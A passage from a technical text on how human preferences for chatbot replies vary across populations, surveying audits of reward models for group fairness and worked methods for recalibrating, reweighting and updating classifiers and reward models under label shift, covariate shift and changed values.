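Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) held the items fixed in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Through the polling company YouGov, they surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help with a blog headline, and prepared four replies to each. One was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Professional translators produced the other language versions, and each participant chose a favourite reply for 20 of the prompts.

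Most of the contrasts came from two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. For each prompt, a person scores 0 on the first scale for choosing a traditional reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational one. The person's position on the scale is the average of these scores. The second scale is scored the same way.

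In all five countries, people's positions varied widely around the balanced middle, with many people in each of the four quadrants formed by the two scales. The countries looked much alike, which is surprising because the World Values Survey finds large differences between countries on the same scales. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their own prompts were about everyday matters, while the survey asks about matters such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. A developer who relied on the survey to predict how Indian and American users would disagree about travel tips would therefore expect too much concept shift.

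The five countries appear to contain similar mixtures of rater types, at least for these prompts and values. A new app that attracts mainly traditional users from the original country might therefore change the mixture more than a move to a new country would.

Some of the variation within countries must be noise. Each person saw 20 prompts, of which about seven concerned each of the two scales. The scores leave out any prompt on which the person chose the default reply, which Americans did 61% of the time, so a typical American has about three scored choices per scale. If people picked at random among the three other replies, their average scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24, enough to scatter them over all four quadrants. Testing whether people's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half would show how much of the spread is real. The similarity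 between countries doesn't have this problem, because an average over 3,000 people is precise.

Leaving out the default reply also hides a difference between the countries. Here is how often people chose it:

| Country | Chose the default reply |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

With this many people, the 26-point gap between the US and India can't be chance, and the items were the same apart from translation. So the populations did judge the same replies differently, but not along the two scales being studied. The reason could be different tastes in style, meaning lost in translation, or less careful answering in some countries, since someone clicking at random would choose the default 25% of the time.

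#### Why similar replies hide changed values

Zhang and colleagues got the contrasting replies for their survey by telling a Llama model to answer from different value perspectives. Language models rarely produce such contrasts by default. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, which matched the positions of only 41% of the people surveyed. The usual way to collect feedback is to draw several replies independently from one or more models and ask people to choose between them. Only 15% of sets of four replies drawn this way contained a traditional reply, and 30% contained a reply with survival values.

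If all four replies express the same values, people with opposite values have to choose based on something else, such as length or friendliness, and may well make the same choice. Suppose population A chooses a traditional reply 70% of the time when one is available, population B does so 30% of the time, and they otherwise agree. If 15% of the sets include a traditional reply, the populations' choices differ by 6 percentage points on average. A developer would probably consider this difference minor, even though the populations disagree strongly about traditional replies.

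Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which a set that already has one kind of reply is less likely to get another of the same kind. They ask one model to write four replies at once and tell it that the replies should represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%. In the example, the average difference would grow from 6 to 24 points, so a developer would need about a sixteenth as many comparisons to detect it with the same confidence.

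They also tested the effect on training. They had GPT-4o choose the replies to PRISM prompts that best fitted a given set of values, such as traditional ones, to simulate a population whose values are known. Language models fine-tuned on its choices among PRISM's original replies became barely more traditional, even though those replies came from 21 different models. When GPT-4o chose among negatively correlated replies to the same prompts instead, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended values better than the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o made some mistakes as a judge, but it made the choices in both conditions.

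PRISM is therefore poorly suited to detecting changed values of this kind, because even a population with thoroughly traditional values would show little sign of them in its choices among those replies.

Some of the models also shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. If a company's model answers Indian users in Hindi and American users in English, the two groups may be judging replies that reflect different values, even when the prompts are identical.

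The public Community Alignment dataset, which is separate from the YouGov survey, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. The annotators chose among sets that included negatively correlated replies. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can measure disagreement on fixed items, which PRISM seldom allows. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to estimate each person's habits and find types of rater. To compare two countries, a developer still has to check that people from both judged the same prompt, and in which language.

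### PLURAL, where a survey supplies the values

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. Given a person's answers, a simple classifier picked the right country out of five (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe) 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This result seems at first to contradict the finding that countries are alike.

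The two results are compatible. Only India and Brazil appear in both comparisons, and the survey's questions are directly about values. More importantly, a classifier can combine many small differences. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with each of 50 unrelated statements. Guessing a person's country from one answer would be right only 60% of the time, but guessing from all 50 would be right about 92% of the time. High accuracy therefore shows that the populations differ somewhere, but the difference on any particular question or chatbot reply may still be modest.

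Agarwal and colleagues turned the survey into training data for chatbots. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept only the questions about what people ought to do. A language model read each respondent's demographic profile and answers, then wrote realistic prompts, each with one reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject. This produced about 500,000 synthetic comparisons, from which a similar classifier identified the country 78.0% of the time. Respondents within a country also differed from one another about as much in the synthetic data as in the survey.

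The survey answers can show a difference in values because everyone answered the same questions, though in different languages. The synthetic comparisons are weaker evidence. The language model was given each person's demographics and wrote different scenarios for different people, so the classifier may partly rely on local details in the scenarios, which would be a difference in items rather than values. Respondents also never chose between these replies. The "preferred" reply is a language model's prediction of how a survey answer, such as one about the importance of family, would carry over to a conversation, and the five-country survey suggests that such attitudes carry over less than one might think.

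PLURAL may still be useful for training. In an automated test, a model that Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned on one country's comparisons was up to 27.7% closer to that country's cultural profile than strong alternatives were. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged such models' replies more typical of their country's values, but the researchers didn't ask them which replies they preferred.

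### Audits of reward models

The studies so far compare people with one another. In an audit, researchers test a finished reward model against several groups of people to find any it serves badly. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited nine reward models using PRISM in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. For each group, they calculated how often the reward model and the user preferred the same one of two replies, then subtracted the lowest group's rate from the highest group's. The table shows the smallest and largest gaps among the nine models, in percentage points.

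| Groups defined by | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |

The gap between the highest and lowest groups grows with the number of groups and with the noise in the smallest ones. Suppose a reward model agrees equally well with ten religions, at 65%, and each religion contributes 200 independent pairs. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points, compared with about 4 if there were only two groups. This may partly explain why religion has the largest gap and gender one of the smallest. For one of the nine models, a gap of 10.1 points between religions wasn't statistically significant, while another model's gap of 7.3 points between locations had a p-value below one in a quadrillion. The p-values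 are also somewhat too small, because the usual test assumes independent pairs, but four replies to one prompt yield up to six pairs from the same person.

Whatever their true size, the gaps can't be divided directly into a part due to proportions and a part due to values, because the users wrote their own prompts. A reward model that is bad at theological questions will agree less with people who ask them more often. A developer could make a first attempt at the division with PRISM by calculating each group's agreement rate within each topic and type of conversation, then applying Kitagawa's formula.

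Li and colleagues also compared groups' answers to PRISM's opening survey, in which people rated how important it was to them that a chatbot be factual, creative, safe and so on. The answers differed significantly between groups, most clearly by religion, location and ethnicity. Black participants, for instance, rated creativity and diversity higher. Because everyone answered the same questions, the mix of prompts can't explain these differences, though different habits with the slider might. But Kirk and colleagues had found that these general ratings correlated only weakly with how people rated actual conversations, so they don't show which replies a group will prefer.

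In a third analysis, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with reward models. Non-religious answers averaged −6.3, Muslim answers −7.1 and Buddhist answers −7.2. The questions were fixed, but no Muslims or Buddhists took part, so the result shows how reward models score GPT-4o's imitations of these groups. This is a legitimate concern about the reward models, but not evidence about any population's judgements.

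They then trained two reward models to give the groups' answers more equal scores. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. The models' scores on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning fell by 3 to 11 points. The method reduces the gap without identifying its cause, and part of the reduction may come from worse agreement with the groups that the models used to serve well.

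#### An audit with shared questions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open reward models, partly with questions from American opinion polls. The poll data contain the answers of 60 groups to 493 multiple-choice questions. Each reward model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages with an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options. The alignment between a model and a group is 1 if these percentages match those of the group's answers on every question, and lower the more they differ.

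Everyone in this part of the audit answered from the same list of questions, and a reward model's percentages are the same whichever group it is compared with. If the model is closer to one group than to another, the reason must be a difference in the groups' opinions, not in the mix of questions. Equal distances don't show that two groups agree, because a model can be equally far from two groups that disagree completely.

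The seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people with low incomes, people with less formal education and people from the American South. They were furthest from Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative.

Reward models' higher alignment with the South and lower alignment with both ends of the political spectrum may be a result of nearly flat scores. A reward model that gives each of four ordered answers 25% has the maximum alignment of 1 with a group evenly divided over the answers, but only 0.65 with a group that splits 70-20-5-5. A model with nearly flat scores will therefore appear more aligned with divided groups than with groups that mostly agree, whatever their opinions are. Comparing each reward model with one that gives every answer equal probability would show how much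 of the ranking this explains.

Elle also used PRISM, where the items weren't fixed, and found that the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. Alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the worst model to 0.930 for the best. A developer whose reward model disagrees with a new population may therefore gain more by trying a different model than by adapting the old one. Prompting the models to represent a particular group, for example with a short description of the person, changed their alignment with that group little and often reduced it.

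*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) benchmarks the group fairness of eight leading reward models, using data built from the metadata of scientific papers. It reports significant unfairness in all eight, with some indication that the better models were also fairer. The data doesn't include two groups' judgments of the same chatbot reply, so this benchmark can't separate differences in proportions from differences in values either.

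### New datasets that aren't new populations

Two studies from 2026 test whether reward models work on preferences they weren't trained on. Neither isolates the effect of a change in people, so their results don't establish how reward models perform on new populations.

In *RMGAP* (2026), Zhou and Li collected 1,097 tasks and had language models write four replies to each in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and chatty. Language models then wrote a new prompt for each reply that made it the most suitable of the four. For example, when the task is to define armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition favours a short, formal reply, while a request for something to tell teenagers at a safety workshop favours a casual one. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two replies 69.97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result for picking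 the right reply out of four was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

These results are poor, but the preference is written into the prompt, so old and new raters would presumably agree that a workshop for teenagers calls for the casual definition. Only the inputs vary, so the test concerns covariate shift. It still shows how agreement can fall without any change in values. If people in a new population are more particular about style and say so in their prompts, the scores of a reward model that handles such requests badly will match their judgments less often.

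Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. They trained a small reward model on one dataset, used it to label more comparisons from that dataset, and trained a larger model on those labels. Then they tested both models on other datasets about the same quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Success on the original dataset often didn't carry over. In one case, the larger model beat the small one by 1.48 percentage points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. In another case, a larger model trained with a variant of the method looked very successful on the original dataset but did slightly worse than the small model elsewhere.

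Le and colleagues say that the prompts, reply style, annotation rules and underlying preferences may all differ between the datasets. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from covariate shift, different instructions or people with different values. The team's remedy suggests that different values don't explain all of the drop. They kept the larger model's internal representations close to those it had before training, which often improved its results on other datasets. In one case, its lead over the teacher rose from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method uses no verdicts from the new dataset, so it can't have taught the model preferences that only the new annotators hold.

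The datasets are also unusual populations. Zhang and colleagues report that 28 people supplied most of the judgements in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, and that 28 annotators produced PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset Le and colleagues used. The preferences in a third, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4 following someone's instructions, so a reward model that does badly on it has failed to predict a language model's judgements.

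## Recalibrating and reweighting when proportions have changed

Studies of user groups rarely settle whether a gap between groups comes from different proportions or different values. A developer who has tested their own two populations may still be fairly confident that only the proportions differ, and in that case the correction is short enough to do by hand.

### Correcting the odds

In the harm classifier's new population, harmful messages have an importance weight of 2 and acceptable ones a weight of 0.75. Suppose the classifier gives a message a 40% chance of being harmful. Among 100 such messages in the source population, 40 are harmful and 60 acceptable. For the target, the 40 count double and the 60 count three quarters, which makes 80 and 45. The corrected probability is 80/125 = 0.64. In odds,

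corrected odds = original odds × w(harmful)/w(acceptable) = (0.40/0.60) × (2/0.75) = 1.78.

The factor of 2.67 is the same for every message. It turns 5% into 12%, 67% into 84% and 90% into 96%.

A developer can make the same correction in two other places. One is the intercept of a logistic classifier, which calculates the log-odds as the intercept plus a weighted sum of features. Multiplying the odds by 2.67 adds log(2.67) = 0.98 to the log-odds, so raising the intercept by 0.98 has the same effect. The feature coefficients don't change, and if they need to, the shift isn't a pure prior shift.

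The other option is to keep the old probabilities and move the threshold. If a rule blocks messages above 70%, its threshold in odds is 2.33. Dividing by 2.67 gives 0.875, or 47%, so blocking everything above 47% on the old scale blocks the same messages as correcting the probabilities and keeping the 70% threshold. A 50% threshold becomes 27%. This works well when only one decision depends on the score, but any other program that reads the probabilities will still get the uncorrected ones. Changing both the intercept and the threshold applies the correction twice.

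### What keeps its order and what doesn't

Multiplying all odds by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the items. The c-statistic therefore stays the same, and a system that generates ten replies and keeps the one it scores as least harmful will still choose the same reply.

The correction matters when a decision depends on the size of the probability. If letting a harmful message through is four times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, the best rule is to block any message whose probability of harm is above 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. A message with an uncorrected probability of 15% gets through, but it should be blocked because its corrected probability is 32%. The same applies to a chatbot that refuses requests when the risk is too high. The correction also raises the average predicted probability of harm across prompts in the new population from 28.6% to the correct 40%.

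The order of replies can also change if the system combines the probability with another score. Suppose a system scores each reply by its helpfulness minus ten times its probability of harm:

| | Helpfulness | Harm, uncorrected | Total | Harm, corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reply | 3 | 5% | 2.5 | 12% | 1.8 |
| Detailed reply | 7 | 40% | 3.0 | 64% | 0.6 |

The detailed reply wins before the correction and loses after it, although the same reply has the higher harm probability in both columns. If the penalty were a multiple of the log-odds instead, the correction would subtract the same amount from both totals and the winner wouldn't change.

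With three or more classes, reweighting can even change how messages rank by their probability of belonging to a single class. Suppose the weights are 1 for harmful messages, 2 for borderline ones and 0.5 for acceptable ones. A message that is 40% likely to be harmful, 50% borderline and 10% acceptable drops to 28% harmful. Another that is 35% likely to be harmful, 5% borderline and 60% acceptable rises to 47% harmful. The first message's probability fell because borderline messages, its most likely alternative, became more common.

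For numerical ratings, *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) uses an importance weight proportional to exp(βy) for a rating y, so high ratings become more common if β is positive. If a model predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² for a reply, the corrected distribution has mean μ + βσ². If β is 0.025 on a scale from 1 to 100, a reply with a predicted rating of 62 and a variance of 100 moves to 64.5, while one with a predicted rating of 60 and a variance of 225 moves to 65.6 and overtakes it. The correction moves uncertain predictions further, just as the two-class formula moves probabilities near the middle more than those near 0 or 1.

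### Calibrating before correcting

The formula assumes that the original probabilities were right for the source population. The overconfident classifier gives flagged messages a 90% chance of being harmful, but the source raters called only 67% of them harmful. In the new population, 84% of flagged messages are harmful, so the original 90% is 6 points too high. Applying the formula raises it to 96%, which is 12 points too high. The developer should first recalibrate on held-out source data, then apply the weights.

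*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* measured how much this correction helps without retraining. The experiments used small photographs in 10 or 100 classes, and eye scans graded for diabetic damage. The table shows the median gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the network's uncorrected outputs.

| | Correction only | Calibration, then correction |
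|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, extreme shift | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 classes, mild shift | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 classes, extreme shift | 14.2 | 24.3 |
| 100 classes, mild shift | 11.9 | 21.1 |
| Eye scans, healthy share down from 73% to 50% | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Eye scans, healthy share up from 73% to 90% | 1.6 | 3.7 |

Calibration more than doubled the gain on the eye scans, which are the closest of these to a real application. The results with 100 classes are harder to interpret because a gain of 21 points under mild shift seems too large to come from the proportions alone. The procedure may also have repaired some other fault in those networks. The paper reports only the maximum-likelihood weights here. According to a footnote, correcting uncalibrated outputs with weights from other estimators sometimes lowered accuracy.

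A correction can also do harm when nothing has shifted, because the estimated weights will differ from 1 by chance. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting only after a test has detected a shift, and leaving the weights at 1 if the confusion matrix is too close to non-invertible. They also recommend that anyone who can choose which items to label collect equal numbers from each class, which makes later corrections more reliable.

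### Retraining on reweighted source data

The developer can also apply the weights during training instead of adjusting the outputs, by multiplying each source item's contribution to the loss by the weight of its class and fitting the model again. Out of 100 source messages, the classifier flags 16 harmful and 8 acceptable ones. With the weights, these count as 32 and 6, so 84% (32/38) of the flagged messages are harmful, the same answer as before. If a model is flexible enough to learn the right probability for every item, reweighting therefore gives the same result as the odds correction, apart from sampling error.

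Retraining does better when the model can't fit every kind of comparison, so fitting one kind better means fitting another worse. In an extreme case, people prefer the longer reply 70% of the time for factual questions and 30% of the time for moral disputes, and a crude reward model uses only length. With three factual questions for every dispute, people prefer the longer reply 60% of the time overall, so the model learns to favour length. The new population has two factual questions for every three disputes, so people prefer the longer reply only 46% of the time. Retraining with weights of 0.53 for factual questions and 2.4 for disputes makes the model favour shorter replies, which raises its agreement with the new population from 46% to 54%. A model that could recognise disputes would reach 70% in both populations without weights.

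Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, because a few heavily weighted items dominate the result. A common estimate of this size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With the weights for factual questions and disputes, 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 6,000.

#### Whether the weights survive training

Large networks are often flexible enough to fit every training label, and then the weights may have no lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect faded. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average. Networks with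 the same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%, so changing the weights affected the predictions no more than changing the starting point did. The effect also faded in a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

The explanation comes from a theorem about simple linear classifiers. If a straight line can separate the two classes perfectly, standard training moves towards the line with the widest margin. That line depends only on where the points are, so weighting them differently doesn't change it. Penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, as did discarding examples instead of down-weighting them. But the strength of the penalty determines how much the weights matter, and Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose that strength. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several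 of the experiments and reached the same conclusion.

Reward models may be less affected, because people often disagree about the same pair of replies, so no model can fit all their verdicts, and because developers can stop after one pass through the data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect from weighting the training data for a reward model with half a billion parameters. The model was trained on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena and tested on comparisons about science, mathematics and coding. Without weighting, its average penalty was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by rating every pair 50–50. Weighting lowered the penalty to 0.557 and raised the typical probability the model gave to the preferred reply from about 52% to 57%.

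Driss and colleagues, however, learned a separate weight for each vote rather than for each class, by calculating how a small change in that weight would affect the penalty on 6,796 labelled comparisons from the target domain. This procedure can favour votes about the right topics, but it can also suppress votes that the target's annotators would disagree with. The improvement therefore shows that weights can influence a reward model, but it doesn't establish that the two datasets differed only in their proportions.

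Two of their other results are useful to a developer with few target labels. Using 250 of the target comparisons to choose the weights and training directly on the rest worked better than training on all of them. A simple rule learned with the small model, which calculates a vote's weight from a numerical representation of its text, also improved reward models with up to seven billion parameters.

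### What is left to adjust in a pairwise model

The developer of a pairwise reward model can adjust only how much each situation counts and the scale of the score differences. The model has no class of verdict whose odds the developer could multiply, and adding a constant to all the scores for a situation wouldn't change any preference probability.

Situation weights belong in averages and in training. To predict agreement with the new population, the developer multiplies the agreement rate in each situation by that situation's new share and adds the results, as in the example where 80% and 60% combine to give 68%. In training, each comparison gets the weight of its situation. This weighting can change which of two replies ranks higher, as it did for the crude model that used only length, but only because the model learned something different. When the reward model is used to train a chatbot,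 the developer can also draw prompts in the new proportions so that the training matches the cases the chatbot will receive.

The scale is a matter of calibration. Temperature scaling divides every score difference by a constant T:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid((r(a) − r(b))/T).

A T above 1 makes the model less confident. A single T for all situations is a compromise that depends on their proportions. Suppose the model gives replies with a two-point lead an 88% chance of winning. That is right for factual questions, but in moral disputes such replies win only 73% of the time. With three factual questions to one dispute, they win 84% of the time overall, so T should be 1.19. With two factual questions to three disputes, they win 79% of the time, so T should be 1.50. The developer can find the new value by reweighting the labelled source pairs, without asking the new population anything.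 Fitting a separate T for each situation (1 for factual questions and 2 for disputes) is better, because those values stay right when the mix changes.

T also affects training. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward score equal to β times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect on the best chatbot as multiplying β by T, so an overconfident reward model moves the chatbot further from its starting point than the human judgements justify.

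### Weights for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, correct outputs need no adjustment. Reweighting can still help a model that could not fit all inputs well, with each item weighted by P_target(x)/P_source(x) instead of by its class weight.

Training a chatbot with a reward model creates such a shift even if the users stay the same, because the chatbot's replies become less like the ones that people judged. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for this by retraining the reward model on the old judgements with new weights. The weight of a pair is

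[π_new(a) × π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)],

where π(a) is the probability that the chatbot writes reply a to the prompt. People's preferences cancel out of the formula because the method assumes that they haven't changed. The chatbot's probabilities are known, so nobody has to estimate the ratio. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this method gave better final chatbots than standard RLHF without collecting any new judgements.

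The weights can become very large. If the new chatbot is 1% more likely to choose each word, a pair of 200-word replies gets a weight of 1.01^400, or about 54. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. A standard remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. Taking the square root reduces 54 to about 7, which makes the result less erratic but adds some bias.

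For a new population of users, the developer also has to estimate the ratio, for example with a classifier that predicts which population an item came from. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that many methods assume the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. Neither assumption is safe for text. If the new users ask about something that the old users almost never mentioned, a handful of old judgements will get most of the weight.

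Poor coverage is a problem even without reweighting. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves an upper bound on how much a reward model's errors can mislead training, and the bound grows with the average squared ratio. For the mix of factual questions and disputes, the average squared weight is 1.65, and its square root is 1.29. If the scores have a root-mean-square error of 0.20 in the source population, their average error in the target population can therefore be as high as 0.20 × 1.29 = 0.26, provided that the errors on each kind of question stay the same.

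LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) show how a change of inputs affects calibration in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They machine-translated texts, their summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and tested a reward model that judges English summaries on the results. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

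| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

The human verdicts are the same in all four rows, so this is pure covariate shift unless the translations changed which summary people would prefer. A temperature fitted on English summaries would leave the model overconfident on translated ones. No temperature would recover the lost accuracy, because the model now ranks some pairs in the wrong order.

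### The cost of a wrong correction

All this assumes the diagnosis is right. For flagged messages, the classifier's original probability is 67% and the corrected one is 84%. The table compares both with the share of these messages that the new raters would call harmful under each of the three explanations for the 38% flag rate.

| Flagged messages | Prior shift | Covariate shift | Changed values |
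|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful according to the new raters | 84% | 67% | 42% |
| Original probability (67%) | 18 points too low | Correct | 25 points too high |
| Corrected probability (84%) | Correct | 18 points too high | 42 points too high |

If values have changed, the original probability was already too high, and the correction raises it further. With a 70% threshold for blocking, the original classifier lets all the flagged messages through, while the corrected one blocks them all, which is 380 out of every 1,000 messages. Under prior shift, 320 of the blocked messages are harmful and 60 are acceptable. If values have changed, only 160 are harmful, and the other 220, more than half, are acceptable to the senders' own community.

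Even a modest change in values can reverse the benefit of correcting. Suppose the new raters object to a fraction r of the messages that resemble the old harmful ones. They then call 84% × r of the flagged messages harmful, and the corrected probability is closer to this share than the original probability is only if r is above about 0.9. For flagged messages, correcting is therefore worse than doing nothing if the new community tolerates more than about a tenth of what the old one considered harmful.

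### Uncertainty sets

A change in proportions can also make prediction sets miss their coverage target, even if nothing changes within any class. These sets are lists of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Suppose they contain it for 80% of harmful messages and 92.5% of acceptable ones. If 20% of messages are harmful, overall coverage is 90%, but if 40% are harmful, it falls to 87.5%.

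Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, restore the promise by weighting the held-out source items. The ordinary method scores each held-out item by how far down the model's ranking the right label was, then sets a cut-off that 90% of the scores stay below. The weighted method sets the cut-off after counting each harmful message as two and each acceptable one as three quarters. If the true weights are known, the lists contain the right label at least 90% of the time, however bad the classifier is. In a simulation and on data about wine quality, lists without the correction fell clearly short, and estimated weights almost closed the gap.

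When a verdict has only two possible values, a list containing both "harmful" and "acceptable" is no help, and Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful. Lists are better suited to sorting prompts into many situations.

The developer can allow for a range of possible shifts, as Choi does for numerical ratings, rather than rely on a single estimate. This makes the intervals wider, but they can still miss the true value too often if the real shift lies outside the range. Widening the range also can't correct for a violation of the prior-shift assumption.

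### Confirming a correction as labels arrive

A developer who has applied a correction can check it against new verdicts as they come in. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, offers a test for this that works like the imaginary gambler's bets described earlier. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. After each verdict, the stake is multiplied by

(corrected probability of that verdict) / (original probability of that verdict).

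For the harm classifier, the multipliers are:

| | Raters say harmful | Raters say acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged message | 0.84/0.67 = 1.26 | 0.16/0.33 = 0.47 |
| Unflagged message | 0.13/0.05 = 2.45 | 0.87/0.95 = 0.92 |

If the original probabilities are right, the average multiplier is 1. As before, a stake above 20 counts as a pass at the 5% level, and the developer can check the stake after every verdict. Under prior shift, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.056 per message, so it should reach log(20) = 3.0 after around 53 labelled messages. Labelling only flagged messages would reduce this to about 38. If values have changed as in the table of costs, the stake shrinks by about 13% per message, and the correction will probably never pass.

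Choi tried the test on simulated regression data. With no shift, it wrongly confirmed the correction in 3.25% of runs of 200 observations. With a shift of one standard deviation, it confirmed the right correction within 50 observations 96.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a conventional test with a sample size fixed in advance. The developer must choose the weights before seeing any of the verdicts used in the test. Wrong weights don't produce extra false alarms, but they can make a real shift harder to confirm.

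Poor calibration produces false alarms. The test wrongly confirmed the correction 36% of the time when the model's stated variance was half the true variance, and 91% of the time when it was a quarter. Similarly, if a harm classifier gives flagged messages a 50% chance of being harmful when the true figure is 67%, and the developer labels only flagged messages, the test will eventually confirm the correction even in the source population.

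Passing the test means that the corrected probabilities predict the verdicts better than the original ones. As Choi stresses, it doesn't show that the weights are exactly right. It also doesn't show that the proportions are what changed. If the messages were the same as before but the new raters were stricter, calling 84% of flagged and 13% of unflagged messages harmful, the correction would pass just as quickly. It may be good enough for setting a threshold today, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that the two populations share the same standards.

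A developer who uses a separate correction for each situation needs a stricter rule, because running several tests makes a false confirmation more likely. Choi recommends ranking the final stakes from highest to lowest. With four independent situations and a 5% limit on the expected share of false confirmations, all four corrections pass if every stake is at least 20. Otherwise, the top three pass if each is at least 27, then the top two if each is at least 40, then the top one if it is at least 80.

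## Deciding how far to update when values have changed

A developer can detect changed values only from the new raters' own verdicts, so the developer has to collect some and then decide how much of the model to update. Fifty verdicts are too few to estimate thousands of new coefficients, but if there are 50,000, adjusting only a threshold would waste data.

### Four degrees of update

Medical researchers face this choice whenever they take a risk model to a new hospital. Let z be the log-odds that the original model gives a message. The lighter updates all have the form

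updated log-odds = a + b × z.

With no update, a is 0 and b is 1. To update only the intercept, the developer estimates a from the new labels and keeps b at 1, which multiplies the odds for every message by the same factor. To update the slope as well, the developer estimates both a and b. Refitting discards z and re-estimates the coefficient of every feature.

In the changed-values account, the harm classifier's new raters call only 20% of messages harmful. With plenty of labels, the lighter updates would give these probabilities of harm:

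| | Flagged messages | Unflagged messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New raters' verdicts | 42% | 6% | 20% |
| No update | 67% | 5% | 29% |
| New intercept (a = −0.76) | 48% | 3% | 20% |
| New intercept and slope (a = −0.77, b = 0.66) | 42% | 6% | 20% |

The new intercept gets the overall rate right but leaves errors in both groups. Adding a slope removes those errors, though the fit is perfect only because this classifier has two outputs. The prior-shift correction, which uses no labels, would have *raised* the intercept by 0.98 on the same messages.

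Both updates keep the messages in the same order as long as b is positive. If the new raters would rank the messages differently, the developer therefore has to refit at least part of the model.

With more than two classes, the lighter updates require more parameters. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, count the parameters for k classes and q features. New intercepts take k − 1, intercepts and slopes together take k(k − 1), and refitting takes (q + 1)(k − 1). Their model sorted early pregnancies into three outcomes using three features, so new intercepts took 2 parameters, and intercepts and slopes together took 6, only two fewer than refitting.

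### Closed testing

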